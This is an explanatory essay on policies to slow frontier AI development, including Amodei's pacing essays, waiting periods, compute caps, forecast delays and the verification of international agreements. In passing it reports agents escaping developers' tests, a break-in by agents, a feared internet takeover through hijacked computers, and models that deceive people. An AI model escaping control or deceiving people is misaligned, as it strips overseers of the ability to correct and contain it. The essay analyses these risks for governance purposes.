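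If nobody knows how to control a sufficiently capable model, developers will either break a law that orders them to keep their models under control or comply with it only formally. They can still decide whether to build the model and whether to run it, so the law would have to apply to those decisions.

Writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. The agents that escaped from developers' tests in 2026 are further evidence that control is unreliable.

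Legislators have sometimes imposed duties that nobody could yet meet, with good results. In 1970 Congress told carmakers to cut the main pollutants in car exhaust by about 90 per cent within five or six years, though none of them knew how. They got extra time, but by 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters. The law worked because carmakers could not sell cars that failed the test. An AI law could likewise forbid developers from running a dangerous model until they can show how they will control it.

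A ban on running a model makes sense only if a loss of control could do irreversible damage and precautions are unreliable. Developers cannot fully control today's chatbots, but the public tolerates the resulting mistakes because most are small. Even when a developer cannot predict what a model will do, it may be able to cut the model off from the internet, limit its tools and watch it closely. For models that do not warrant a ban, the law can set conditions on how developers run them.

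### Ways to slow development

The simplest way to slow development is a voluntary delay. In July 1974 a group of leading American biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied until scientists agreed on precautions at a conference the following February. But most of these researchers worked at universities on public money, while an AI developer that waits may lose customers and investors.

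A law could also require a safety case before release, which is a documented argument that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors found the argument unconvincing, the developer would have to stop until it had dealt with their concerns. Westover expects this to fail at present because auditors have no principled way to judge such arguments and would be under heavy pressure to let progress continue, so they would probably approve dangerous models. Blocking only dangerous releases may also mean stopping too late.

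Legislators could directly limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government do this. A regulator might, for example, forbid developers to use any model with more than twice the time horizon of the best model six months earlier. But developers learn a model's time horizon only after training it, so even if the rule kept them from using the model, someone could still steal it. The rule would also give developers a reason to test their models badly.

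Limits on inputs, such as training compute, apply earlier. But a fixed cap on training compute would still allow rapid progress if the compute needed for a given ability kept falling tenfold a year. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) therefore prefers to cap the compute companies use for AI research and development. That would also slow the experiments they run to find more efficient methods.

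The most drastic measure is an agreed pause, in which every participating company or country stops specified work for a time. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused nuclear weapons testing in late 1958, with no treaty or inspections. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

### Amodei's two essays

In July 2026, before Amodei's essays appeared, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to slow AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), said that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

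In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

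He proposed a plan in three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

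Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but again calls for a slowdown. The essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the waiting period. The government could also block a model's release, training or internal use through a well-defined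 procedure.

Amodei now wants federal law to let states be stricter in most areas, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his passage on this with approval. Amodei's essay goes much further on both state law and the power to block models than the draft bill Anthropic was circulating in October.

Anthropic also took two voluntary steps, as reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) and elsewhere. First, it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Second, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training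 each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable AI.

### What the delays achieve

Using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, Lifland estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay's length. The estimate is so small mainly because Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better training methods with the models they already have, and the delayed run can use whatever they find.

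Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The model also counts only the postponement, not any safety gained from better-protected weights or more careful training. Those gains were Anthropic's main purpose, so the delay may be worth more than the figure suggests.

Waiting periods would have a larger effect if companies applied them to every new model.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated postponement |
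|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for each model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
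| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The figures for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). The delay is longer than the waiting period because it accumulates over several generations of models, but it is still fairly short because researchers can use the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their results do not independently confirm Lifland's. All the estimates are medians or single results from a very uncertain forecast.

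In the September essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that the proposed waiting period would provide far less time than that. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) writes that Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, resembled a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the only safe course is to stop. After reading the second essay, Häggström changed the driver's reduced speed from 50 to 85.

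A six-week halt by every developer at once would postpone progress by the full 42 days, at least 14 times Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's delay. Six weeks is about 0.4 of a doubling at the current rate (1.4 months / 3.6 months). If the best public models had a 27-hour horizon when the halt began, their horizon would still be 27 hours at the end, instead of about 35.

That result assumes that companies stop their research as well as their training runs, and that they do not make up the lost time afterwards. But chipmakers would keep making chips during the halt, and researchers would return with new ideas, so companies would probably recover some of the lost time. Even a perfect six-week halt would be far too short for new legislation, since the Digital Omnibus, an unusually fast law, took nearly six times as long.

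### Why developers do not slow down alone

Amodei says that frontier developers in the United States are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose about half of it by stopping for six weeks while competitors carried on. If all of them stopped together, their order would stay roughly the same and the public would gain time. Each company therefore has a reason to support a joint slowdown while refusing to slow down alone.

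Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the idea. Altman said progress should be slower than it could be but would still be rapid. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). If Meta kept going, it could gain customers and staff from companies that slowed down. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI said it would not do so in 2026 while it worked on safety.

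A private agreement could also break competition law, which forbids competitors to agree to hold back products. In 1969, for example, the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring since the 1950s to delay equipment that reduced smog. The companies settled without admitting guilt. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to work on safety, which is true of precautions it takes alone. But an agreement about how fast each company may improve its models would be safer under a statute that set the limit and let outsiders check it.

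The White House has shown little interest in such a statute. At the end of September it offered developers terms that Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. The accord the developers signed does not set a pace for development.

Europe's response was mixed. On 16 September the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could support their "efforts to pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). The same week, Soares reports, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. But the AI Act does not limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Sceptics in the European Parliament noted that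 most leading developers are based outside the EU, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026).

### When only one country slows down

A limit in one country may shift development to another. Developers could train models in foreign data centres, researchers could take jobs abroad, and foreign competitors could overtake the companies that obey. Legislators can prevent some of this by applying the limit to a company's training runs worldwide, but a foreign company with no business in the country would remain free to continue.

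Amodei estimates that American models usually lead Chinese models by no more than 6 to 12 months. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies continued at full speed, the lead would last that long at most. If American companies slowed to half speed instead, it would last twice as long, or 12 to 24 months at most. In general, a lead of L months lasts L / (1 − r) months if the leader continues at a fraction r of its normal speed.

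This calculation may be too pessimistic about American companies' position. Chinese developers learn partly from American models, so they may slow down too when there is less to copy. The United States can also restrict their access to advanced chips, and Mowshowitz notes that Amodei supports three related bills. But export controls may make China less willing to cooperate on safety.

Lifland does not think such a lead provides enough time, because making advanced AI safe would probably take many years. A slowdown would therefore have to include China. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try to negotiate. If the talks failed, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Amodei is more optimistic about safety and more worried about authoritarian states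 building powerful AI first. Much of their disagreement is about whether making AI safe would take a year or two, or much longer.

### Checking chips and data centres

An agreement would last only if each side could detect cheating. Training a frontier model takes so many chips and so much electricity that hiding it is difficult. An advanced chip from 2022 or 2023 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. A 90-day training run of 10^26 operations would therefore need about 32,000 of these chips. With cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 35,000 American homes.

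Governments could check compliance by counting chips as manufacturers sell them, since a few companies make nearly all the most advanced ones. Satellites can find large data centres, and electricity suppliers know how much power they use. Training a new model looks much like running an old one for customers from outside the building, so inspectors could visit to see which the operators were doing. In a similar arms control arrangement, American inspectors stayed near the gates of a missile factory in the Russian town of Votkinsk from 1988 to 2001, while their Soviet and later Russian counterparts watched a factory in Utah.

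These checks will get harder as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability fell tenfold a year, a developer could train an equally capable model two years later on about 320 chips, which would draw less than half a megawatt. Chips that governments failed to count before an agreement would then matter much more. Verification would be most reliable if governments began soon and limited only the largest projects.

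Amodei compares a speed limit on AI with Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter an attack. The first such agreement, in 1972, limited the launchers that satellites could count, but both sides then fitted more warheads to each missile. A cap on training compute risks a similar result, because AI developers would work harder to get better results from each calculation.

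### How long an agreement might take

Governments discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for 13 years before they agreed, on 21 November 2026, to start developing international rules. Experts now have two years to draft a text. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, governments have not decided whether the text will be binding. At the current rate, AI time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in those two years.

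An agreement on frontier AI could involve far fewer countries at first, perhaps only the United States and China. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took ten days to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, after years of failed talks. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on inspections. A small group can therefore act quickly if its members already want an agreement and choose limits they can check.

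Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. The United States and China have started with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a more modest step that could help them prevent a misunderstanding but does not slow development.

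### The costs of a slowdown and how to use the time

Delaying AI also delays its benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, getting it six weeks later would mean about 70,000 more deaths. But if the delay lowered the chance of a disaster killing 100 million people by 0.1 percentage points, it would prevent 100,000 deaths on average. Nobody knows the real numbers. Governments can reduce the harm from delay by limiting only research that makes frontier models more capable, so that doctors and scientists can keep using existing models.

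A slowdown could also concentrate power. As with licensing, officials could favour particular companies, and the leading developers could use a joint agreement to keep out competitors. Supporters reply that a limit on capability would affect the leaders first and give others time to catch up. Without a limit, the first company to automate AI research might gain an even more dangerous advantage. A pacing law would still need the same safeguards against favouritism as a licensing law.

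Since an open letter proposed a six-month pause in 2023, critics have also asked what developers would do with the extra time. Amodei agrees that a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and act on their own, so researchers can now study those problems directly.

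Legislators also need a plan for using the time that a slowdown gives them. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and some other viruses more dangerous. Advisers studied the risks, and officials adopted a procedure for reviewing such experiments before lifting the pause in December 2017, more than three years after it began.

The 126 days that a 60-day waiting period might provide would not be enough for a law like that, or even for another Digital Omnibus. A regulator with staff and legal powers could test several new models and revise its safety tests in that time. One that still had to hire testers or ask the legislature for permission would use up most of the time before it could begin.
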